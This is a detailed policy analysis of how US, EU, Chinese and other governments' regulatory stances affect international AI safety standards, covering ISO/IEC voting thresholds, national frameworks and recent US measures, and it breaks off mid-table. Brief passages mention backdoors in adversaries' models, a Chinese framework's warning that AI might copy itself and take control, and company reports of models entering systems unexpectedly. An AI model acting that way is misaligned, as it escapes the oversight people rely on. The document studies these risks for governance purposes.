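# How differences between governments on AI regulation affect international AI safety standards

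## What an AI safety standard is and how governments influence it

An AI safety standard is a shared specification of how to assess, limit or report the risks of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether or not the law requires its use. It might describe how a company should organise its risk management, or set the tasks and scoring for a test of whether a model helps users build weapons. Standards bodies, government agencies, companies and groups of states all write these standards. Developers that sell in many countries generally want the same specifications to apply in all of them.

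Governments disagree about how to regulate AI. The European Union (EU) has a general law, the AI Act, while the United States has no federal equivalent and in China the state directs the field. A government's regulatory stance is its settled position on which AI risks to regulate, how binding the rules should be, who checks compliance and how far to accept rules made abroad. That stance affects shared standards at a few points. At some, a dissenting government with enough allies can stop a standard, while at others it can only decline to use the result.

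### Five kinds of standard

A formal technical standard is issued by a recognised standards body under fixed rules for drafting and voting. A national framework is one government's guidance on managing AI risk. An evaluation protocol specifies tasks, test conditions and scoring closely enough that two laboratories testing the same model should get comparable results. A code of practice lists what developers commit to do. A political commitment is a promise between governments, usually too general for an engineer to apply.

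| Kind | AI example | Who writes it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI | An international committee of national standards bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| National framework | The US AI Risk Management Framework | A government agency | Voluntary, though a legislature can attach legal benefits to its use |
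| Evaluation protocol | A US pilot on telling AI-written text from human text | The body that runs the test | None in itself; a regulator or buyer may act on the score |
| Code of practice | The G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (2023) | Seven governments and the EU | Companies choose whether to follow it |
| Political commitment | The Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Diplomats of 28 countries and the EU | No legal force |

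The US framework and the text pilot come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) reports that AI-written summaries in the pilot increasingly resembled human writing, but detection software could still tell the two apart reasonably well. Governments also test models jointly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

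One kind of standard can supply material for another. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) traces the G7 code to an earlier agreement between the United States and the EU. NIST has begun to publish "zero drafts", texts meant as raw material for formal standards, with one on testing and another on documenting datasets and models. Formal standards also arrive late, so governments that want shared standards for the newest systems have to rely on the less formal kinds. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI standards division, noted in mid-2026 that no consensus standard yet existed for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions.

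### From proposal to publication

The formal route matters most for international politics because its members vote on proposals and can reject them. It runs through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. AI standards are written by SC 42, a subcommittee of the two organisations' joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, with 40 published documents and 61 active projects. Participating members, or P-members, must vote and contribute, while observers receive the papers and may comment.

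The procedure changed recently. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, announced a common rulebook that took effect on 5 October 2026 and replaced, among other things, a separate supplement for JTC 1. In that rulebook ISO/IEC (2026) lay down these steps, which an optional preliminary study of up to 24 months may precede:

1. *Proposal.* A national body, the committee's secretariat or certain outside organisations propose new work, and the P-members vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. Two thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee the size of SC 42, at least five of the approving members must also nominate experts to do the work. A "no" without a written justification does not count.
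2. *Working draft.* A working group of experts writes the text and continues until its members agree on it.
3. *Committee draft.* National bodies send comments, usually within eight weeks, and the group revises until the chair judges that there is consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. *Enquiry draft.* Every national body in ISO and IEC may vote, including those outside the committee. The ballot lasts 12 weeks.
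5. *Final draft.* If the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies usually hold a last six-week vote, after which nobody may alter the technical content.
6. *Publication*, within six weeks.

"Consensus" in the third step is a technical term for the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required. Sustained opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership alone decides whether their opposition counts as sustained.

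A standards project now also lapses automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 months allowed. The deadline is meant to keep projects on schedule, but it may also make delay more useful to a delegation that dislikes a project and cannot outvote its supporters. The rule is too new for anyone to have observed this effect.

### How many votes it takes to block

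An enquiry or final draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one quarter of all votes cast by national bodies are negative. Neither count includes abstentions or negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose SC 42 votes on a testing standard, and all 49 P-members take part and nobody else does. If 36 vote yes and 13 vote no, support is 73.5%, above the required two thirds, but the draft fails because the negative share is 26.5%, above the one-quarter limit. If one opponent had voted yes instead, the negative share would have been 24.5% and the draft would have passed. The smallest group that can block the draft is therefore 13 countries, and the quarter rule sets that number.

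| Who votes yes or no | Votes cast | Fewest "no" votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| All 49 P-members | 49 | 13 |
| 40 P-members, with nine abstaining | 40 | 11 |
| All 49 P-members and all 26 observers | 75 | 17 if all are P-members, otherwise up to 19 |

Blocking is therefore easier when lukewarm supporters abstain and harder when voters outside the committee vote yes. But once 17 P-members vote no, the two-thirds test fails no matter how many outsiders vote yes.

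Turnout can be far lower than this. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22's *Ballot Information* (2023) records an enquiry vote on a standard about vulnerabilities in programming languages. Only 17 national bodies voted, so five objections would have been enough to block the standard, but none objected, and all 16 P-members that voted approved it.

No single government can block a standard, but a bloc might. The parent committee's May 2026 plenary papers list 25 P-members, including the United States, China, Russia and ten EU states (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). If only those 25 voted, seven negative votes would be enough. The ten EU members could supply these by voting together, while the United States or China would need six allies.

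Governments probably exert most of their influence before proposals reach a vote, rather than by openly defeating them. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee passed its resolutions at the October 2024 plenary unanimously unless otherwise noted. This is weak evidence of agreement on substance, since such resolutions often deal with housekeeping such as setting up a joint working group. But it is consistent with delegations settling or dropping contested matters long before a vote.

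### Where government policy enters

Each country's national standards body casts one vote in SC 42. The US body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit organisation, while China's, the Standardization Administration, is part of the state. Experts are supposed to act in a personal capacity, and chairs and convenors must set aside their national positions. But national bodies choose whom to appoint, and the appointees' salaries come from their home countries.

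Committee officers have some power, because the chair judges consensus and a convenor runs the drafting group. In late 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed an American chair and committee manager, and convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China for the five main working groups. The chair has held the post since the committee began. According to ISO, his term runs to the end of 2027, when the post should pass to someone else because the new rules limit a chair to nine years. ANSI, as the secretariat, will nominate a successor, and two thirds of the parent committee's voting P-members must approve the choice. The European Commission has no vote, but as a liaison organisation of the highest category it may appoint experts and propose new projects.

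Funding determines a good deal before drafting begins. The national body that holds a secretariat has to fund the staff, document handling and meeting arrangements, while others pay for the experts' travel and time. More than a third of the national bodies in SC 42 come from developing countries, by ISO/IEC JTC 1's count, but voting costs much less than keeping engineers in drafting meetings for three years. Because five members must nominate experts, the countries that fund experts control the agenda. A risk that only three or four countries will pay people to work on normally gets no standard, even if forty would vote for one. Kerry accordingly urged the US Congress to fund NIST's standards work and to make participation eligible for research tax credits. China's 2021 strategy also provides for incentives to take part. Governments also give more mundane support. Japan's economy ministry,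 for example, commissioned the Japanese translation of Rossi's notice about the new rules.

Governments can also influence a standard by supplying its first draft. Those who propose a standard must make every effort to attach a working draft, and people who join later spend much of their time amending it. This may help explain why NIST produces zero drafts, although NIST also presents them as a way to widen participation.

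Legislators influence a standard by giving it a role in law. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and cited in support of a particular law. A delegation whose domestic law will rely on a standard in this way needs requirements precise enough for an auditor to check, while a delegation with no such law can accept general advice and may well prefer it. The two can therefore disagree about whether a provision should be mandatory, even when they hold much the same view of the underlying danger.

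Finally, governments decide whether to adopt a standard at home. ISO and IEC members may republish an international standard as a national one, but governments can leave it out of their laws. World Trade Organization rules push states towards international standards where these exist. However, Kerry points out that the relevant agreement covers products and not services, and companies sell much of their AI as a service. A government that loses the vote on a standard can therefore often ignore the outcome. Blocking a standard is worth the effort mainly when the country's companies would have to follow it anyway because customers or foreign regulators demand it.

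### American, Chinese and European systems

Industry leads standard-setting in the United States. A 1995 statute and Circular A-119 from the White House budget office direct federal agencies to use privately developed consensus standards unless that would be unlawful or impractical. ANSI accredits the many private bodies that write these standards and represents the country in ISO and IEC. NIST coordinates the government's involvement. An agency can make a standard binding by writing it into a regulation, as the Energy Department did in 2023 with an ISO method for testing industrial pumps.

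The US government cares about the result even though it calls standards work "industry-led". A White House strategy of May 2023 claimed a leading role for the federal government on standards that touch national security. Kerry thought this exception could override much of the industry-led approach if officials read it broadly. The language was blunter by 2026, when Schlenoff listed positioning the country "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" as one of the four aims of NIST's AI work. His slides also describe the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of NIST, as assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI.

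In China, the Standardization Administration leads standards work, individual ministries oversee their own sectors, and all of them answer to the Communist Party, but companies do most of the drafting. China's 2021 strategy calls for adopting more international standards, taking a larger role in the bodies that write them, and building standards partnerships through the Belt and Road Initiative and the BRICS group. Participants in international committees told Kerry that Chinese delegates were often constructive, and that attempts to game the process had mostly failed because reviewers rejected weak proposals. This evidence is testimony rather than a count of proposals and outcomes, and it predates much of the current rivalry over AI.

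The European system lies between the two. A 2012 regulation lets the Commission request standards from recognised European bodies, and the resulting harmonised standards replace national ones in the member states. Only about a fifth of European standards begin with such a request; industry proposes the rest. The European bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts, sometimes with changes. If they fail to deliver what the Commission requested, the AI Act allows the Commission, on limited grounds, to write its own "common specifications". EU countries also hold most of the secretariats in ISO and IEC, according to Kerry. This is a considerable advantage because secretariats nominate chairs.

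In all three systems, company engineers write most of the text. The systems differ more in who can order that a standard be written and in what the state may do if it objects to the result.

### Law, standards and beliefs about risk

Governments can have different laws, use different standards, or believe in different risks. People often confuse these three kinds of disagreement, but each can occur without the others.

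Suppose two countries use the same test, which poses 100 questions about dangerous pathogens, allows one attempt at each, and fails any model that gives usable help on more than 20. A new model gives usable help on 30. The first country's regulator bars the model from sale until the developer has fixed it, while the second country only requires the developer to publish the score. The laws differ greatly, but the standard is the same, so the developer runs the test once and both governments accept the result. The second government may be just as worried about pathogens as the first. It may trust its courts to hold careless developers liable, or its legislature may never have given anyone the power to ban a model.

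Suppose instead that both countries ban any model that fails, but the second allows ten attempts at each question rather than one. A model can then pass in one country and fail in the other, and its developer has to test it twice. The countries have the same laws and fears but different standards, and engineers could remove the difference without changing either law.

Governments may also disagree about the risk itself. If one government thinks that AI adds nothing to the danger from pathogens, it has no reason to send experts to help write a test for that risk or to spend money running it. But governments with different concerns can still want the same test. For example, one may want to test a model's hacking ability because it is worried about criminals, and another because it is worried about a rival's army.

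As first enacted, the AI laws of two American states, Colorado and Texas, both accepted NIST's framework or another recognised one, but they gave compliance different legal effects. Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations* describes how Colorado's original act required organisations that deploy AI to run a risk programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Those that complied also gained an affirmative defence, an argument that a defendant can raise and prove to escape liability. Texas offers the defence but does not require companies to follow a framework. A Texas company that ignores the frameworks therefore loses only the defence, whereas under Colorado's original text it would also have broken the law. A Colorado working group later proposed deleting the references to outside standards. According to Compliance Hub (2026), the Texas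 law has applied since 1 January 2026, while Colorado amended its act and postponed it to 1 January 2027.

The separation is less clean while a standard is still being drafted. Once a country's law bans the sale of AI systems that fail a test, every company that sells there has a reason to care where the pass mark falls and will lobby its delegation over it. The two imaginary countries could share their pathogen test easily because it already existed. If they had written it together, the country with the ban would have faced hard lobbying over whether the limit should be 20 answers or 40, and the other country would have had much less at stake.

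## What the main governments want from AI rules

A government judges a proposed standard partly by the effect it would have under that government's own rules. Each government's approach to regulation has several parts, and governments that agree on one part may disagree widely on another. Commentators often place these approaches on a single scale from strict to lax, which doesn't show those differences.

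### Five dimensions of a regulatory stance

A government's position on AI rules consists mostly of five choices. It decides which risks to regulate, since cyberattacks and biased hiring software require different tests. It decides how binding the rules are, from published advice to bans backed by fines. It chooses whether the developer, an auditor the developer pays, or a state agency checks compliance. It chooses whether checks happen before a system's release or only afterwards. And it decides how far to accept tests, standards and obligations from other countries or international bodies.

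These choices vary independently. A government can test models before release even if no law punishes developers for refusing, and another can impose binding duties but let companies check their own compliance. The table shows the positions of eight governments in early December 2026.

| Government | Risks it stresses | How binding | Who checks | When | Rules made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
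| United States (federal) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, rivals' AI | Voluntary commitments, with export controls in reserve | Security agencies, CAISI, auditors that companies hire | Before release for the strongest models | Rejects global governance; wants US-led standards |
| European Union | Fundamental rights, health and safety, large-scale risks from the strongest models | Law with fines | Companies, national authorities, the Commission's AI Office | Before sale and during use | Uses international standards that fit its law |
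| China | Unlawful content, social stability, harm to minors, cybersecurity | Binding measures for public services, plus guidance | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Before public launch and during use | Prefers UN forums; adopts international standards selectively |
| United Kingdom | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | Existing law, plus testing by agreement | AI Security Institute, sector regulators | Often before release | Takes part in joint testing |
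| Japan | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | A law without fines, plus voluntary guidelines | Companies; ministries can investigate | Mostly after release | Builds on G7 principles |
| South Korea | High-impact uses, AI-generated content, the largest models | Law with small fines | Science ministry | Before release and during use | Applies its law to foreign companies |
| India | Deepfakes, discrimination, malicious use | Guidelines and existing law | Existing regulators | Mostly after release | Favours voluntary measures |
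| United Arab Emirates | Bias, privacy, unsafe systems | A charter of principles, plus sector rules | Sector authorities | Varies by sector | Aligns some security rules with the United States |

"Loss of control" means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. The American row leaves out the states, several of which have binding AI laws.

### The United States since 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the federal government. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, called even this order light-touch because much of it relied on voluntary commitments. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) argued that the order's burdens would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological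 lead. Trump also told agencies to revise or rescind any actions they had taken under the order that conflicted with protecting that lead.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST hosts, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the centre was to uphold national security standards while assuring innovators that standards would not limit them. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports the department's complaint that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

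The centre now has a third name. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. The legal definition of AI stays the same for now, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. NIST has been updating its wording, and its page on the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the page still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the earlier initials, CAISI.

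Two parts of the centre's mission on that page are in tension. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. But it also represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and works with other NIST staff to ensure US dominance of international standards. The same office therefore measures the dangers of American models and argues against foreign laws that might rely on such measurements. Its tests may be sound, but this dual role gives a European regulator good reason to want to repeat them.

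The federal government has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Justice Department to challenge them in court. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a two-part University of Turku analysis by the legal researcher Xiaotong Sun, reports that in a March 2026 policy framework the White House urged Congress to bar states from regulating model development and argued against creating a federal AI regulator. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

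The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched on 17 February 2026, addresses a field that still had no consensus standard by the middle of the year. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three strands:

- industry-led standards, together with US leadership in international standards bodies;
- open-source protocols through which agents can work with other software;
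- research on the security of agents and on their identity, meaning how a system can tell which agent is acting and on whose authority.

NIST staff working on standards hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, according to the agency's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The agency also asked for public comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April. None of this requires companies to do anything, but it lets the United States prepare drafts on agents before most governments have decided what they want from agent rules.

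#### Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026 the administration was also taking more interest in models before their release. In May, GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies had agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave this practice a formal structure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment, which slightly overstates its novelty given the May agreements.

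The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

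1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model goes to selected partners, which may be well before ordinary customers can use it. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

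The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological weapons, discrimination and loss of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which is how a security agency would see it.

Critics have focused on how the government uses this power. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish proposals and courts can review the result. The finished framework has stayed confidential, and advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,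 called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The "voluntary" label had already become somewhat less credible in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the lack of a clear public process in that episode.

The secrecy also matters for international standards, because laboratories in London or Tokyo cannot repeat a classified test unless the US government shares it through intelligence channels. Conner found several questions unanswered, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could obstruct joint testing even when all the engineers agree on the method.

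#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

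Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Instead, the companies are to meet regularly and develop standards among themselves.

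Dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
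| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards to be audited against. If each company writes its own minimum, two companies could pass their audits while meeting quite different standards. In the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House does name one subject for the controls, which is whether models enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Three of the signatories had reported such incidents, so a common test for them may be the easiest to agree on.

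#### Is this still deregulation?

The United States regulates AI lightly in formal law. It has no general federal AI statute, the White House opposes creating a regulator, and Trump said when he announced the AI Responsibility Accord that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a move back towards light regulation after the June order.

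But the government now does much more to check AI models than it did in early 2025. The NSA decides which models need special handling, and officials examine some of them before release. Federal officials also have a say in who gets those models first, and have shown they will use export controls against a company that resists. The government has written few public rules but keeps considerable power over individual companies, so its approach is better described as discretionary than deregulatory. It may still write more rules, since the accord leaves open whether its measures might become law, and the task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

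A government that regulates AI at its own discretion is harder for other governments to work with than one that is strict or lax. They can align a test with a published rule, or write their own where no rule exists, but they cannot align one with a confidential framework.

The administration's position on foreign rules has been more consistent. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the US delegation that rejected global AI governance in New Delhi in February, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September he told the UN Security Council that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. This is hard to reconcile with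 CAISI's instruction to resist foreign regulation of American technology, because some countries that regulate for themselves will regulate American products. The two positions are compatible only if the administration objects to particular foreign rules it considers excessive, rather than to all foreign rules.

### China's laws, measures and standards

China regulates AI through layers of rules rather than a single AI act. A national law gives a general mandate, ministries issue binding measures for particular kinds of service, and standards committees specify how to meet those measures.

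The Cybersecurity Law sits at the top of China's AI rules. An amendment passed by the legislature in October 2025, and in effect from 1 January 2026, brought AI into national law for the first time, Sun writes in the University of Turku analysis. The amendment commits the state to support AI research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment, but it contains little detail on what developers must do.

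China's ministries write the detailed rules, usually with the Cyberspace Administration of China in the lead. Between 2022 and 2023 they issued rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. Since September 2025 providers have also had to put both visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. Measures on chatbots that imitate human companionship followed in April 2026; the draft had covered emotional manipulation and the protection of minors. That same month, ten departments issued guidance on ethics review. It provides for government-organised experts to review high-risk cases, such as systems that can influence public opinion or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake.

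Technical committees then turn such duties into tests. The most important for safety is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Under its 2024 technical document on generative AI services, a provider had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks, draw at least 1,000 of them and show that at least 90% of the model's answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse. The document was not a law, but a public chatbot needed official clearance under the binding measures, and providers used these tests to support their applications, so in practice few could ignore them. Harmonised standards have a somewhat similar role in the EU, except that in China the authorities can look at the results before a service opens to the public.

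Most of the listed risks concerned content, including threats to state power, discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of individual rights. Frontier risks appear instead in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. In the first version, the committee warned that AI could reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. In the revision, it made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and added a scheme for grading risks. So Chinese standards officials recognise the dangers that concern Western safety institutes. But the framework is guidance, and China has not yet written its view of extreme risks into binding rules. Neither version of the framework sets a level of dangerous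 capability at which a developer must stop.

China's system is less uniform than this layered description suggests. The industry ministry has its own AI standards committee, and Sun counts more than 50 Chinese AI standards by early 2026. Local regulators have acted against services that never filed with the authorities. Other enforcement protects companies, such as the cases against operators of counterfeit DeepSeek websites that the market regulator publicised in February 2026. Abroad, China prefers UN bodies and stresses the needs of developing countries, according to the second part of the University of Turku analysis.

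### The European Union and five other governments

On paper, the EU has the strictest AI rules of the large powers. Its AI Act is a binding law that sets duties according to the risk of each use, and its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. General-purpose models have separate duties, which the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026. Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop a code of practice for these models. The law relies heavily on technical standards, and because these were late, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Providers of many high-risk systems will still check their own compliance.

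The United Kingdom tests AI models extensively but regulates them lightly. Existing regulators apply existing law in their own sectors, while the AI Security Institute, a government body, examines frontier models by agreement with their developers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the institute published its first report on frontier trends in December 2025, based on research on more than 30 systems. The UK therefore has the staff and data to help write an evaluation protocol, but it has no power to bar a model that does badly on it.

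Japan passed an AI law in 2025, mainly to promote research and use. Ministries can investigate misuse and give guidance, but the law contains no fines. Most practical instructions are in voluntary guidelines for business, which the economy ministry last revised in March 2026. Japan also led the G7 process that produced the 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI, so it tends to favour international texts that companies can adopt without new legislation.

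South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes AI and imposes binding duties. It requires stricter measures in high-risk sectors, according to People's Daily's *Global AI Governance* (2026). Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must also manage safety risks, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Such a fine is small for a multinational company, so for now the law's influence depends more on reputation and the ministry's guidance than on punishment.

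India chose not to write a dedicated AI law for now. Its November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws, voluntary measures and a national safety institute that supports research and testing. The declaration from the summit India hosted in February 2026, as quoted by MeriTalk, stressed "industry-led voluntary measures". Many governments negotiated the declaration, so it is only indirect evidence of India's own view, but it matches India's domestic policy.

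In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates treats AI chiefly as an industry to build. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and its 2024 charter lists 12 principles on matters such as safety, bias and privacy. State-backed investors own parts of the AI industry, so the government has a financial stake in the largest projects it would regulate. The country is unusually willing to accommodate foreign rules. In 2025 it agreed to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States, because it wants American chips.

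### An attempt to measure the differences

Placing governments in a table requires judgement, and a systematic measurement would be better. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published one in November 2026. The writers came mainly from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as a co-lead. They used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators in six groups. A grade of S or A, the top two tiers, means that a country has "relatively stable arrangements" for the matter being graded.

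The percentage for each group of indicators is the share of its grades that were S or A. For example, the four indicators on institutions gave 96 grades for 24 countries, and about 49 of these, or 51%, were S or A.

| Group of indicators | Share of grades in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
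| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including agents, open models and supply chains | 27% |

The individual indicators are more relevant to shared standards. Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and 14 had them for taking part in international mechanisms. Only seven had them for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders, six for reporting incidents, and five for controlling how developers deploy risky systems. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. Many more countries can therefore help write a standard than can supply the evidence to test it or act on the result.

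Income explains part of the pattern. The 13 high-income countries scored well above the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones. The two lower-income groups had similar overall scores. Because the poorest group has only three countries, replacing one could change its average considerably.

The World Internet Conference measured countries' readiness rather than their regulatory stance. A country with strict compulsory testing and a country with well-run voluntary testing could both earn an A. Two countries with the same view of regulation could receive different grades because only one can afford a testing laboratory. The conference warns against treating the grades as a ranking. Relying on public documents also favours governments that publish a lot, and most of the contributors work for Chinese institutions and companies, which might affect what was counted. To measure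 how far governments' stances differ, researchers would have to code the content of each country's rules, ideally with several people coding the same texts separately, and then compare countries one dimension at a time.

### What the three-way summary gets wrong

A common summary is that the EU prioritizes rights, the United States the market and China state control. It comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose categories Sun takes as a starting point. Sun also cites Wenlong Li's objection that these labels miss conflicts between domestic interests, the gap between written rules and enforcement, and how regulation and industry affect each other.

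The three labels fit the reasons governments give for their policies, and a reader could correctly predict from them that the EU would have a general law and the United States would not. They are much less useful for predicting who checks AI systems and when. An intelligence agency decides which American models need special handling, and officials in both China and the United States examine some systems before the public can use them, a similarity the labels would not lead a reader to expect.

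The label "market" doesn't fit American regulation below the federal level. According to Sun, nearly 40 states considered AI legislation in 2025. California requires large developers to reduce risks. A San Francisco company may face more binding AI law at home than it would in London.

The European Commission has proposed simplifying the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, to save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The European Parliament and the member states resisted some of the proposals and added a ban on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. The EU's institutions pursue both rights and competitiveness but weigh them differently. China's government controls content but also has a strong industrial policy. It has protected a leading AI company from imitators and supports AI research by law, and companies do much of the drafting of its standards.

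The remaining countries fit the three categories worst. South Korea has a binding law but also actively promotes AI, while the UK has state testing of AI but no general AI law. Vietnam is a one-party state, but its relatively comprehensive AI law, which took effect in March 2026, is closer in form to the EU's single act than to China's separate measures. Li Yan, who directs a cybersecurity institute at a Beijing think tank, gave People's Daily a different set of three categories: regulation-oriented, development-oriented and balanced. These don't rely on national character, but they again place governments on a single scale, and almost every government would call itself balanced.

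The EU, China and several American states have all adopted or proposed rules that make companies disclose when AI produced a text or an image. European lawmakers can defend this as a right to know, Chinese officials want to trace who spread a false picture, and American legislators often want to prevent fraud or protect elections. Despite these different aims, all of them need a marker that survives when someone copies the file.

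## When governments that disagree still gain from a common standard

Governments that want labels on AI-generated images for different reasons can all use the same label, but they have to agree on one. If European and Chinese software use different hidden markers, neither can detect the other's labels. This is a coordination problem, because each government would rather have a common marker than none but would like that marker to be its own.

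In a cooperation problem, the standard imposes a burden, such as months of testing before a model's release, and each government does best if others bear it while its own companies avoid it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as free-riding on other people's investment in safety. Agreeing on a text solves most of a coordination problem but much less of a cooperation problem, because a government can sign the text and then not follow it.

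### Choosing between two acceptable standards

Suppose states A and B each have a test for the same risk, and developers want to run only one. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
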